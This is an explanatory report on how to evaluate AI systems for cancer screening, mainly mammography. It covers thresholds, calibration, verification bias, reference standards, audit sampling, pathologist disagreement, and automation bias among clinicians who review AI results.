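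A threshold can stop working even when the area under the ROC curve stays the same. When NHS researchers ran Google's AI silently on live screening, the area was 0.98, the same as on older mammograms from the same two services. With a threshold based on the older data, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers. After about two weeks the team changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

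### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates, so that about 5% of women given a 5% chance of cancer have it. ADNEX was not well calibrated in the data that Van Calster and colleagues used, where 23% more patients had cancer than it predicted.

Some AI systems don't output probabilities. The Mirai breast cancer risk model gives scores with no fixed scale, so *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* used 114,229 local mammograms to find the score that marked the top tenth of women. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* describes a model for tissue slides whose scores varied from one group of patients to another, although the laboratory test it was meant to match gave fairly consistent results. The researchers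 developed a way to rescale the scores.

Good calibration lets a service predict how many cancers it would dismiss. If the AI gives 50,000 women an average probability of 0.1%, about 50 of them should have cancer. But in a population where 0.8% of women had cancer, a model that gave every woman a 0.8% probability could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in choosing whom to dismiss. A model can also be well calibrated across a whole programme but poorly calibrated for one scanner. Even a correct forecast of 50 cancers doesn't show whether clinicians would have found them or whether missing them is acceptable.

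Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on medical judgements about harm. Using ADNEX's 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each patient with cancer who correctly receives one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so there is no single correct threshold.

A common shortcut is to choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This values a percentage point of each equally, although in screening a point of specificity affects more than 100 times as many women. Blum and colleagues used this method, and their single threshold flagged 18.6% of mammograms in a programme that recalled 3.1% of women. That threshold might be adequate for deciding which cases get another reading, but not for deciding which women to recall.

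### Why a pooled figure cannot replace local testing

Ciurescu and colleagues searched for studies published from 2015 to 2025 and pooled the ROC areas from 14 of them, which covered 1,214,885 examinations. The average area was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92). That interval describes uncertainty about the average, so a programme considering AI needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall. It ran from 0.73 to 0.96. With an area of 0.73, the AI would rank a woman with cancer below a woman without it in 27 of 100 random pairs, compared with four at 0.96.

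None of the factors the reviewers tested lets a programme predict where in the range its own result would fall. Newer studies did not report better accuracy than older ones, and studies with an artificially high share of cancers did not differ from those with ordinary screening populations. The four European studies averaged 0.93 and the six from outside Europe and North America averaged 0.84. However, region overlapped with the choice of software, its version and the way programmes read mammograms, and the reviewers warn against treating geography as the cause.

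The comparison with radiologists varied just as much. In a study by Marinovich, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83 for the AI and 0.93 for the radiologists. In a Korean study by Kwon, it was 0.80 for the AI and 0.74 for the radiologists. An average of the two would not describe the comparison in either place, because the AI did worse than the radiologists in the first study and better in the second.

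Pooling sensitivity and specificity instead doesn't help much. Across nine studies, sensitivity averaged 73.3% and specificity 92.4%, but the researchers chose their thresholds differently. Three studies matched the specificity of a human reader, four used a threshold from the vendor or the model itself, and two picked the threshold that performed best on the same data they used to report accuracy, which inflates the result. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of all these accuracy estimates as very low.

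They also cite a UK regional programme where the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold. While adjusting the threshold locally, the team evaluating the AI found that its recalls roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The team had to set a separate threshold for each software version to bring the recall rate down to 13.0%. The programme could not have predicted either problem from published averages.

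### The yield of a check

The yield of clinician checks is the number of cancers found only because a clinician reviewed the case, divided by the number of checks. Suppose clinicians review 20,000 cases that the AI classified as negative and recall 246 women, six of whom have cancer. The yield is 6 in 20,000, or one cancer per 3,333 reviews. The other 240 recalls are false alarms, or 40 for each cancer found.

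The reviews take 228 hours and the recalls 246, based on the Norwegian averages of 41 seconds per reading and one hour of radiologist time per recall. Finding each extra cancer therefore takes about 79 hours, more than half of it on recalls.

The table shows the same calculation for the invented example, double reading of the low-scoring Norwegian screens, and the second reader in the Dutch study of 99,013 screens.

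| Check | Cancers found by the check | Screens per cancer found | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 6 | 3,333 | 40 |
| Double reading, low scores from Transpara 1.7 | 32 | 2,504 | 39 |
| Double reading, low scores from Transpara 2.1 | 10 | 8,048 | 109 |
| Dutch second reader, all screens | 82 | 1,207 | 6 |

Each Norwegian screen was read twice, so the number of readings per cancer is twice the number of screens per cancer. Updating the software cut the yield of reading low-scoring cases by more than two-thirds, with no change in the radiologists' work. A service that measured the yield with one version could not assume the same yield with the next.

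Whether a yield justifies the check depends on how many false alarms a service will accept to find one more cancer. Van Calster and colleagues describe a measure of this trade-off called net benefit. For a check, it is the number of extra cancers found minus the weighted number of extra false alarms. The weight is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of finding one cancer. With a weight of 1/50, the invented check scores 6 − 240/50 = 1.2, a small gain. With a weight of 1/30, it scores 6 − 240/30 = −2, a net harm even before counting the clinicians' time.

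A low yield doesn't prove that the AI is safe, because the cases may contain few cancers or the clinicians may be failing to see them. Among the screens that Transpara 2.1 scored as low risk, radiologists found only 10 of the 77 cancers. Some of the other 67 were probably invisible on the mammogram, but inattentive readers would also produce a low yield. A service therefore has to look at interval cancers alongside the yield.

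If another reader would have recalled the same woman anyway, the check should not be credited with finding her cancer, because it would have been found without the check.

### The case record

These measures depend on details that a service has to save for each case, most of them at the time of reading. The table lists the fields and what goes wrong without them.

| Field | What fails if it is missing |
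|---|---|
| AI version | The cancer rate among dismissed cases and the yield mix results from different software |
| Raw score | No one can calculate the ROC area or calibration, or test another threshold |
| Threshold in force | The cancer rate among dismissed cases, because no one can reconstruct which cases the AI would have dismissed |
| Clinician's opinion before seeing the AI result | The yield, because no one can tell which cancers the clinician found unaided |
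| Clinician's opinion after seeing it | The count of decisions that the AI changed, for better or worse |
| Reason for any override | The separation of AI errors from cases where the clinician knew more, such as a reported lump |
| Final decision | The recall rate and the share of recalls that prove to be cancer |
| Pathology | The detection rate, the share of recalls that prove to be cancer, and all results by tumour type |
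| Follow-up | The interval cancer rate and the full cancer rate among dismissed cases |
| Scanner, including software and settings | Results by device, so a failure on one machine disappears into the average |
| Site | Local recall and detection rates, and any comparison between centres |
| Age, breast density, ethnicity and first or later screen | Results for each of these subgroups |

Follow-up makes the largest difference to the accuracy figures. In the NHS study, the AI's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only cancers found at the initial screen, but 54% when they added cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, including those found at the next screening round.

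A service should also record where the AI placed its mark, because the AI can flag a woman who has cancer but mark the wrong breast, as in the German case. In the NHS study, the AI flagged 25% of the women who later had interval cancers, but its mark matched the cancer's location in only 58% of those cases.

Records need to include the scanner's software version, image processing and dose settings as well as its make and model. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 498 UK machines and found seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. Image processing also differed, and some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose while others used up to 150%. Most of this information is already in the header of each image file, so software can copy it without extra work for clinicians, but someone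 has to map where each manufacturer stores the processing settings.

Other fields take more effort to record. In *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024) describe a silent run in South Birmingham in which they recorded each woman's age, breast density and type of screen, along with the scanner's manufacturer, the features on the mammogram, the biopsy method and the pathology. These fields are enough to calculate most subgroup results. But the AI gave only a recall or no-recall decision, with suspicious areas marked on the image. Without the underlying scores, no one could work out how a different threshold would have changed the results.

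English screening services may struggle to keep such a record with their existing systems. At the time of the NHS study, the national breast screening software could not automatically store AI results, and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed relied on paper to move cases from one reading step to the next. Ethnicity data were often incomplete, and local databases did not always include every interval cancer.

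## Establishing the true diagnosis when most patients have no biopsy

A service can complete most of the case record within days of the mammogram but may wait years to learn whether the woman had cancer. A biopsy gives the most reliable answer, but clinicians reserve it for findings that look suspicious. In the Dutch study of second readers, only about 14 in every 1,000 screens led to a biopsy. For nearly everyone else, researchers have to infer the diagnosis from weaker evidence.

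A service therefore learns about its false alarms within weeks, but about its missed cancers only if they are found later. Begg and McNeil (1988) listed incomplete verification and the lack of a definitive reference test among the biases that can undermine studies of new radiological tests, and both problems apply equally to AI.

### What can stand in for a biopsy

The reference standard is the evidence that researchers accept as the true diagnosis. The table compares the usual choices.

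| Reference standard | Delay | Main errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Days to weeks | The needle can miss the tumour, and pathologists disagree about borderline tissue | High, and too invasive for people with normal results |
| Expert panel | Weeks to months | The panel cannot see a cancer that leaves no sign on the image, and its members disagree | Several specialists' time for every case |
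| Cancer registry linkage | The follow-up period plus the registry's own delay | Missing or late records, and cancers that no one has diagnosed yet | Low per person once the records are linked |
| Next screening round | Two years in Norway, three in England | Some cancers began after the first mammogram, and some women do not return | Almost nothing extra, because the screening happens anyway |
| Several years of follow-up | As long as the researchers choose | A growing share of the cancers are new | Low per person, but the results describe old equipment |

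Registry linkage, which matches screening records to a regional or national list of cancer diagnoses, can find cancers missing from the screening service's own files. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the NHS study with 39-month follow-up, filled gaps in the local records by adding known interval cancers until each service matched its nationally reported rate.

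Researchers who use registry data must wait for follow-up to be completed. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms with three years of follow-up. They had images from 2019 to 2022 but could not use them because the follow-up was incomplete. Researchers can run new AI software on old images, but they cannot use those images to test it on scanners installed later.

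A negative result at the next screening round provides some reassurance that a woman who had no biopsy was cancer-free. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined why two AI systems gave high scores to women without cancer. They counted a woman as cancer-free only after two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. This standard is strict, but it excludes women who stop attending, who may differ from those who continue.

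Two radiologists then reviewed 120 of these high-scoring mammograms, knowing that none of the women had cancer. They had earlier mammograms for half of the women and called 93% of that group negative. They called only 58% negative in the other half, for whom they had no earlier images. They scored most of the remainder as "probably benign", which in Norway is enough to send a case to consensus. The two groups contained different women, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an expert panel's verdict depends heavily on what it is shown. A panel that judges AI results from a single set of images will confirm some false alarms that a radiologist with the full file would dismiss.

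### Longer follow-up lowers measured sensitivity

In *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues (2026) counted the cancers among 55,010 women who attended one UK screening site. Screening found 463, and another 260 appeared within 40 months of a negative result. Their figures show that the measured sensitivity of the same readings depends on the length of follow-up.

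| Follow-up | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers so far | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 463 | 53 | 90% |
| 2 years | 463 | 131 | 78% |
| 40 months | 463 | 260 | 64% |

Schurz and colleagues found an even steeper fall in Sweden, where the measured sensitivity of double reading was 93% with 12 months of follow-up, 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48. Swedish women return for screening about every two years, so the longer periods also include cancers that radiologists found at later screens.

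None of these percentages is the true sensitivity. If the follow-up is short, a slow-growing cancer that the readers missed will not yet have appeared, so their normal result counts as correct. If it is long, tumours that did not exist on the day of the mammogram count as missed. A sensitivity figure is therefore of little use without its follow-up period, and figures with different periods are not comparable.

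The length of follow-up also affects comparisons between AI and radiologists. Most cancers found within a year are found because a radiologist recalled the woman, so radiologists' decisions largely determine which cancers count. If the AI flags a cancer that both radiologists missed, the flag counts as a false alarm unless the cancer is diagnosed before follow-up ends. In the Swedish data, radiologists clearly outperformed all three AI systems with 12 or 24 months of follow-up but not with 36. Schurz and colleagues suspect that this bias explains why an earlier review by Freeman and colleagues concluded that 94% of the AI systems it covered were less accurate than radiologists.

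They recommend 36 months as the shortest follow-up that avoids favouring radiologists, but their evidence is weak. They chose 36 months because the AI and the radiologists performed about equally at that point. As follow-up lengthens, a growing share of the cancers are ones no reader could have seen, so the gap between a good reader and a poor one would shrink in any case. Equal results at 36 months could mean that the comparison has become fair, or that it has become too insensitive to show a difference.

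Interval cancers are more informative when split by year. Clinicians at the UK site re-examined the earlier mammograms of women with invasive interval cancers and could see signs of 28 of the cancers in retrospect. These were about 24% of the invasive interval cancers that appeared in the first year (10 cancers), 12% of those in the second (8) and 8% of those in the third (10). A rise in first-year interval cancers after a service reduces its checks would therefore be stronger evidence of missed signs than the same rise in the third year, but with numbers this small, a service would need to pool several years or sites to detect it.

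Interval cancer counts also depend on what other tests women have. At the UK site, nearly all women with interval cancers had noticed symptoms. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, extra MRI scans of women at high risk detected nine of 18 interval cancers. A service that offers such scans will record more interval cancers, and record them sooner, than one that reads mammograms equally well but doesn't offer the scans.

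### Verification bias

Researchers who cannot wait for follow-up sometimes calculate accuracy only from the patients who had biopsies. Suppose an AI system assesses 10,000 patients and flags 1,000. All 1,000 have biopsies, and 300 have cancer. Of the 9,000 patients it does not flag, 450 have biopsies for other reasons, and nine of those 450 have cancer.

| | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
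|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 180 |

Every patient the AI flagged had a biopsy, compared with only one in 20 of the others. Calculating sensitivity from biopsied patients alone therefore includes all the cancers the AI caught but only a fraction of those it missed. This error, called verification bias, makes the resulting sensitivity of 97% (300 of 309 cancers) too high.

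To correct for the missing biopsies, researchers apply the cancer rate among biopsied unflagged patients to the whole unflagged group. Nine cancers in 450 biopsies is 2%, and 2% of 9,000 patients is 180 cancers. The AI therefore detected 300 of about 480 cancers, a sensitivity of 62.5%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in the journal *Biometrics* in 1983. If N₁ is the number of flagged patients and p₁ the cancer rate among those of them who had biopsies, and N₀ and p₀ are the same quantities for unflagged patients, then:

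sensitivity = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

Specificity instead rises, from 39% among patients with biopsies (441 of 1,141) to 93% after correction (8,820 of 9,520). The predictive values don't change, since the cancer rate is 30% among flagged patients and 2% among unflagged ones both before and after correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* confirms that predictive values are unbiased when the test result alone decides who gets the reference standard. This helps a service that wants to drop checks, because its main safety figure, the cancer rate among dismissed cases (here 20 per 1,000), is one minus the negative predictive value.

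The correction assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who did not. But clinicians choose whom to biopsy. They may well biopsy a patient who has a normal AI result but also a lump, and that patient is more likely to have cancer than others with a normal result. Suppose the 8,550 unflagged patients without biopsies have a cancer rate of 0.2% rather than 2%. They would then have about 17 cancers instead of 171, the AI's true sensitivity would be 92%, and the correction would have made a good system look poor. The biopsy results would be the same in both cases, so researchers could not use them to determine which sensitivity was right.

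Researchers who know why patients had biopsies can apply the correction separately to each group, which makes the assumption more believable but can leave the estimate dependent on a single biopsy. Suppose 500 of the unflagged patients had a lump and 400 of those had biopsies, while 50 of the other 8,500 did. If all nine cancers found by biopsy were in patients with lumps, the estimate is about 11 missed cancers and a sensitivity of 96%. If eight were in patients with lumps and one was not, that one cancer counts as 170 in the estimate, and the sensitivity drops back to 62.5%.

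This instability is a general weakness of the method. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical study of 500 patients in which 40 of the 400 with normal scans had biopsies. If five of those 40 had cancer, the corrected sensitivity was 57%. It was 77% with two cancers, 87% with one and 100% with none. The paper also reports simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which about 10% had the reference test and the true area under the ROC curve was 0.75. In most of the simulations, the corrected area fell between 0.58 and 0.86, a range that includes both nearly useless and good tests.

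Published results have the same problem. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical screening test in which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced that to 70%. A study of heart scans had 32 verified missed cases, and adding or removing seven or eight of them changed its sensitivity by only about three percentage points. The formula is the same in both, so the stability of the estimate depends on how many missed cases the researchers have confirmed. AI systems accurate enough to be considered for less checking will usually have few confirmed missed cases.

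*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example, extending the correction to three prostate cancer tests in 403 men. Of the 221 men with negative results on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, which he was given because a computer system had marked a lesion on his MRI scan. The method uses that one man to represent the other 220, so if his biopsy had shown cancer, it would have assigned cancer to all of them. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to give the reference test to a random selection of people with negative results.

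### Designing and weighting an audit sample

An audit sample follows the same principle. Software picks the cases at random, so clinicians cannot choose the more worrying ones, and the sample represents all dismissed cases. Taking biopsies from randomly chosen women with normal mammograms would be hard to justify, so in breast screening the review is normally a full reading, with further tests only if the reader finds something suspicious.

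The simplest design gives every dismissed case the same chance of being audited. If the AI dismisses 20,000 cases and clinicians audit 1,000 of them, each audited case represents 20, so one cancer found in the audit implies about 20 among all the dismissed cases. Because the count is so small, the 95% confidence interval is calculated with exact limits. It runs from about 1 to 111 cancers, or from almost none to between five and six per 1,000 dismissed cases.

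A service can learn more from the same amount of reading by auditing a larger share of the cases with scores just below the operating threshold, where missed cancers are more likely. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 dismissed cases have scores close to the threshold and the other 18,000 have lower scores. If the service audits 500 from each group, it selects one in four of the cases near the threshold and one in 36 of the rest.

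The sample no longer resembles the dismissed cases as a whole, so the service has to weight each case by the inverse of its selection probability. A cancer near the threshold counts as four, and a low-scoring one counts as 36. If clinicians find four cancers near the threshold and none among the low scores, the estimate is 16 cancers. Without the weights, 4 cancers per 1,000 cases would imply 80 among 20,000, five times the weighted estimate.

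Whether this design is better depends on how the AI scored the missed cancers. If there are actually 20, with 16 near the threshold and four among the low scores, a simple random audit of 1,000 cases would include one of them on average, while the uneven audit would include about four. The typical error in the estimated total would fall from about 19 cancers to about 14. The improvement is modest because each low-scoring cancer found has a large weight. Finding one would raise the estimate from 16 to 52. If most missed cancers had very low scores, perhaps because the AI didn't respond to that type of tumour, oversampling near the threshold would make the estimate worse. The service must also give every dismissed case some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that clinicians never review.

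Schurz and colleagues tested weighting on nearly 41,000 Swedish examinations from 2017 for which they already knew who had cancer. They took all 867 examinations with cancer and five times as many without, then weighted those without so that each represented about nine. The accuracy figures and confidence intervals closely matched those from the full set, using about an eighth of the images. This is good evidence that weighting works, but they could use fewer images because they knew which women had cancer before choosing the sample. An audit of dismissed cases cannot choose its sample this way, because its purpose is to find the cancers.

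An audit that relies on reading images also misses cancers that readers cannot see. If radiologists like those in the Norwegian study had audited every screen that the newer version of Transpara scored as low risk, they would have reported roughly 10 of the 77 cancers, and weighting would not have revealed the rest.

The UK interval cancers show a similar pattern. Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues compiled reviews of the invasive cases and found that 87% of the earlier mammograms had looked normal or benign. That percentage probably overstates the problem for AI, because two human readers had already screened out most of the visible cancers. If only the AI has read a mammogram, a cancer it missed may be easier for a person to see.

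An audit in which clinicians read the dismissed cases therefore estimates only how many cancers a clinician would have caught. To estimate how many dismissed patients had cancer, a service has to link their records to the cancer registry and wait for later diagnoses to appear. Linkage costs little per person, so the service can include all dismissed patients, not just those in the audit sample.

### When pathologists and panels disagree

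Even a biopsy does not always settle the diagnosis. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight expert pathologists to examine slides of 792 skin lesions that doctors at German hospitals had suspected were melanoma. The pathologists classified each lesion as an invasive melanoma, a non-invasive melanoma, a mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. Agreement was lowest for non-invasive melanoma, with all eight agreeing on only 10 of 73 lesions.

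Breast pathology has the same problem. *Progress in Medicine* (2015), a year-end editorial in *PLOS Medicine*, cites a study by Elmore and colleagues that found 96% agreement on invasive breast cancer but 48% on atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who re-examined biopsies they had already diagnosed repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ (cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) and 53% of atypias.

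Errors in the reference standard limit how accurate an AI system can appear. In the German study, the panel's diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's for 118 lesions, or 14.9%. An AI system that matched the panel every time would be marked correct for only 85% of lesions if it were scored against the local pathologists. Its sensitivity for melanoma of either kind would be about 86%, because the panel reclassified 41 of the local pathologists' melanomas as moles or other conditions. A system that copied the local pathologists' mistakes would score higher. This can easily happen when developers train and test a system on diagnoses from the same laboratory.

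The effect is larger when cancer is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have cancer, and a panel of readers identifies all 100 but also labels 1% of the other 9,900 as having it. That adds 99 false cancers to the reference standard. A perfect AI system would flag only the 100 real cancers, so it would appear to miss the other 99, and its measured sensitivity would be about 50%.

Using more experts helps, but it takes a lot of their time. In *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three pathologists read 240 slides independently and then needed several meetings to agree on the diagnoses. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish specialists reviewed ten biopsies on which local pathologists had failed to agree, then held two online meetings to discuss them.

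Some cases remain undecided however many experts review them. The German panel had no majority for 72 lesions, so its most experienced member decided them, diagnosing 37 as invasive melanoma and six as non-invasive melanoma. Across all 792 lesions, this pathologist had diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than any other member. One person's tendency therefore shaped the reference standard for the hardest cases. Leaving those cases out would be worse, because it would make accuracy look better than it is. The 37 lesions labelled invasive included 34 melanomas no more than 1 mm thick, a third of all the thin invasive melanomas in the study.

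For some tests, no later event can reveal who was right. In lung cancer, pathologists estimate what share of tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1, which helps doctors choose the treatment. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, any two of three pathologists put a case in the same category 75% of the time, and all three did so for 62% of 199 cases. An AI system that agreed with one of them 75% of the time would be about as consistent as another pathologist, so a target of 95% agreement with a single pathologist would mostly reward imitating that person's habits. A more informative evaluation would compare the AI's agreement with each pathologist to the pathologists' agreement with one another.

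## How reliably clinicians catch AI errors

Clinician review of AI cancer diagnoses protects patients less if clinicians tend to miss the same cancers as the AI. This matters because people often justify using AI in cancer diagnosis by arguing that clinicians will catch its mistakes before they reach patients.

Suppose 1,000 women have cancer, the AI misses 10% of the cancers and clinicians miss 20%. If the errors are independent, clinicians miss 20% of the 100 cancers that the AI missed, and 20 women (2%) go undiagnosed. If clinicians instead miss 60% of those 100 cancers, 60 women (6%) go undiagnosed. Clinicians could miss 200 of the 1,000 cancers overall in both cases, so their average accuracy would be the same. If a study reports only the two miss rates, the number of cancers missed by both the AI and clinicians could be anywhere from 0 to 100.

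Clinicians and AI miss some of the same cancers, partly because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. In the Norwegian data from Larsen and colleagues, double reading by radiologists missed 21% of all cancers, but 67 of the 77 (87%) that the newer software scored as low risk. The radiologists read the mammograms before the software scored them, so the AI cannot have influenced them. Some of those 67 tumours probably did not exist at the time of the mammogram, which exaggerates the overlap, but independent errors are clearly a poor assumption.

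The AI's result can also influence the clinician. Hiding it until the clinician has recorded a first opinion prevents it from influencing that opinion, but doesn't make a faint tumour easier to see.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in a busy session who signs off a mammogram as negative because the AI has marked nothing, and so misses a small tumour.

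In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
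|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and no one knows how they would have graded the 12 mammograms without AI.

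In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real AI product and did measure unaided reading. Ten NHS readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. Fourteen of the mammograms showed cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with AI. If the AI misses 10% of all cancers, a clinician with these detection rates would leave 2.9% of all cancers undiagnosed unaided but 6.1% with AI, almost the same as in the invented example.

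However, automation bias may not explain the whole drop. The readers also cleared more of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged when they used the AI (39%) than when they didn't (21%). Readers who followed the AI would have cleared fewer. The readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would have led them both to miss more cancers and to clear more healthy women. The AI's scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had marked something for recall unaided, but only two did after seeing these scores.

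Eye-tracking gave only modest support for the idea that readers searched less carefully. On the cancers the AI missed, their gaze settled 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without, a fall of 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of the tumours and judged them harmless. In another eye-tracking experiment, described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, they spent more time on the areas containing tumours, and their overall accuracy improved. The two results are compatible, because the AI's marks can draw attention to the tumours it has found and away from those it has missed.

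Automation bias may be part of a wider tendency to accept advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Second readers in England recalled more women when they could see that the first reader wanted to, which may reflect the same tendency.

It is not clear how to prevent this. Dratsch told RSNA that it could help to show the probability behind each AI output, explain how the system reasons and make users feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities can do little about a cancer that the AI has not marked, because there is no output to attach a probability to. Training may not be enough either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice.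 All of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

### Rare cancers

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that this could affect AI triage. If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and AI removes half the exams, all of them cancer-free, the rate among the rest rises only to 0.8%, so cancer is still rare for the clinicians who read them.

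The problem is much worse for a clinician who checks the cases the AI considers normal. Among the 80,483 Norwegian screens that the newer software scored as low risk, double reading found ten cancers. At that rate, a reader who checked 5,000 such cases a year, the English minimum, would see a cancer that radiologists can find about once every 19 months. Ordinary English screening finds about 45 cancers in 5,000 women. Staying alert for something so rare is hard, and a reader who had stopped looking properly would get almost no feedback showing that they were missing cancers.

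Experiments with test sets cannot measure this loss of vigilance. Forty of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used showed cancer, so the readers had good reason to stay alert. Clinicians may therefore miss more of the AI's errors in practice than in such studies.

### Overruling a correct AI

Clinicians can also reject a correct AI result. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues measured how often pairs of readers did this when arbitrating old NHS cases. The table shows the number of cancers among the 45,602 women whose mammograms the AI could analyse. "Flagged" means that at least one of the two initial readings recommended recall. Next-round cancers were found at the following screen, about three years later.

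| Cancers | Total | Flagged by two readers | Recalled after arbitration | Flagged by one reader or the AI | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

Before arbitration, adding the AI more than doubled the number of interval and next-round cancers flagged, from 51 to 124. Arbitration reduced the number from 51 to 21 without the AI and from 124 to 31 with it, removing almost all the potential for earlier diagnosis. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer: 13 whose cancers the original screen had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers.

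Clinicians also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it flagged for recall. Accepting all the rejected recommendations would have meant recalling 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. Just under 4% of the women in the overruled cases had cancer, compared with 20% of those the AI pathway did recall. Overruling the AI was therefore often reasonable, even though it was wrong for 93 women. Warren and colleagues mention that the AI's output could also be used to prompt earlier follow-up or additional imaging, which would give clinicians an option between recalling a woman and waiting three years.

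Some of the AI's recommendations were counted as correct even though it had marked the wrong place. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so arbitrators who found nothing at the mark were right about it. For 24, it had marked only the cancer, and for another 20 it had marked the cancer along with areas that were not cancer. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only some of their cancers.

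Earlier mammograms probably contributed too. The arbitrators could use them, but the AI could not. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI pathway. An area that has not changed since the last screen usually looks harmless, even when it is a slow-growing cancer. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable when earlier images were available, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, which are usually benign). Fifteen said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

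Overruling correct AI findings can leave more cancers undiagnosed than errors that the AI and the clinician share. In the example of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI and the clinician made independent errors and both missed 20 cancers. The AI alone found another 180. If arbitrators rejected half of those 180, 110 women would go undiagnosed, or 11% instead of 2%. The 2% figure assumes that everyone accepts a correct result from either the AI or the clinician.

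### Errors that clinicians and AI do not share

The clinician's check is still useful. Even when using AI, the median reader in the experiment by Taib and colleagues found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed.

Results from screening programmes also show that clinicians and AI make different mistakes. In the German programme, radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI did not flag. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, an Australian study, reports that the AI gave its highest score to 63 of the 67 cancers in the screening round, so a service that relied on that score alone would have missed four. But experts judged that radiologists had overlooked visible signs of five of the 12 interval cancers, and the AI gave all five its highest score.

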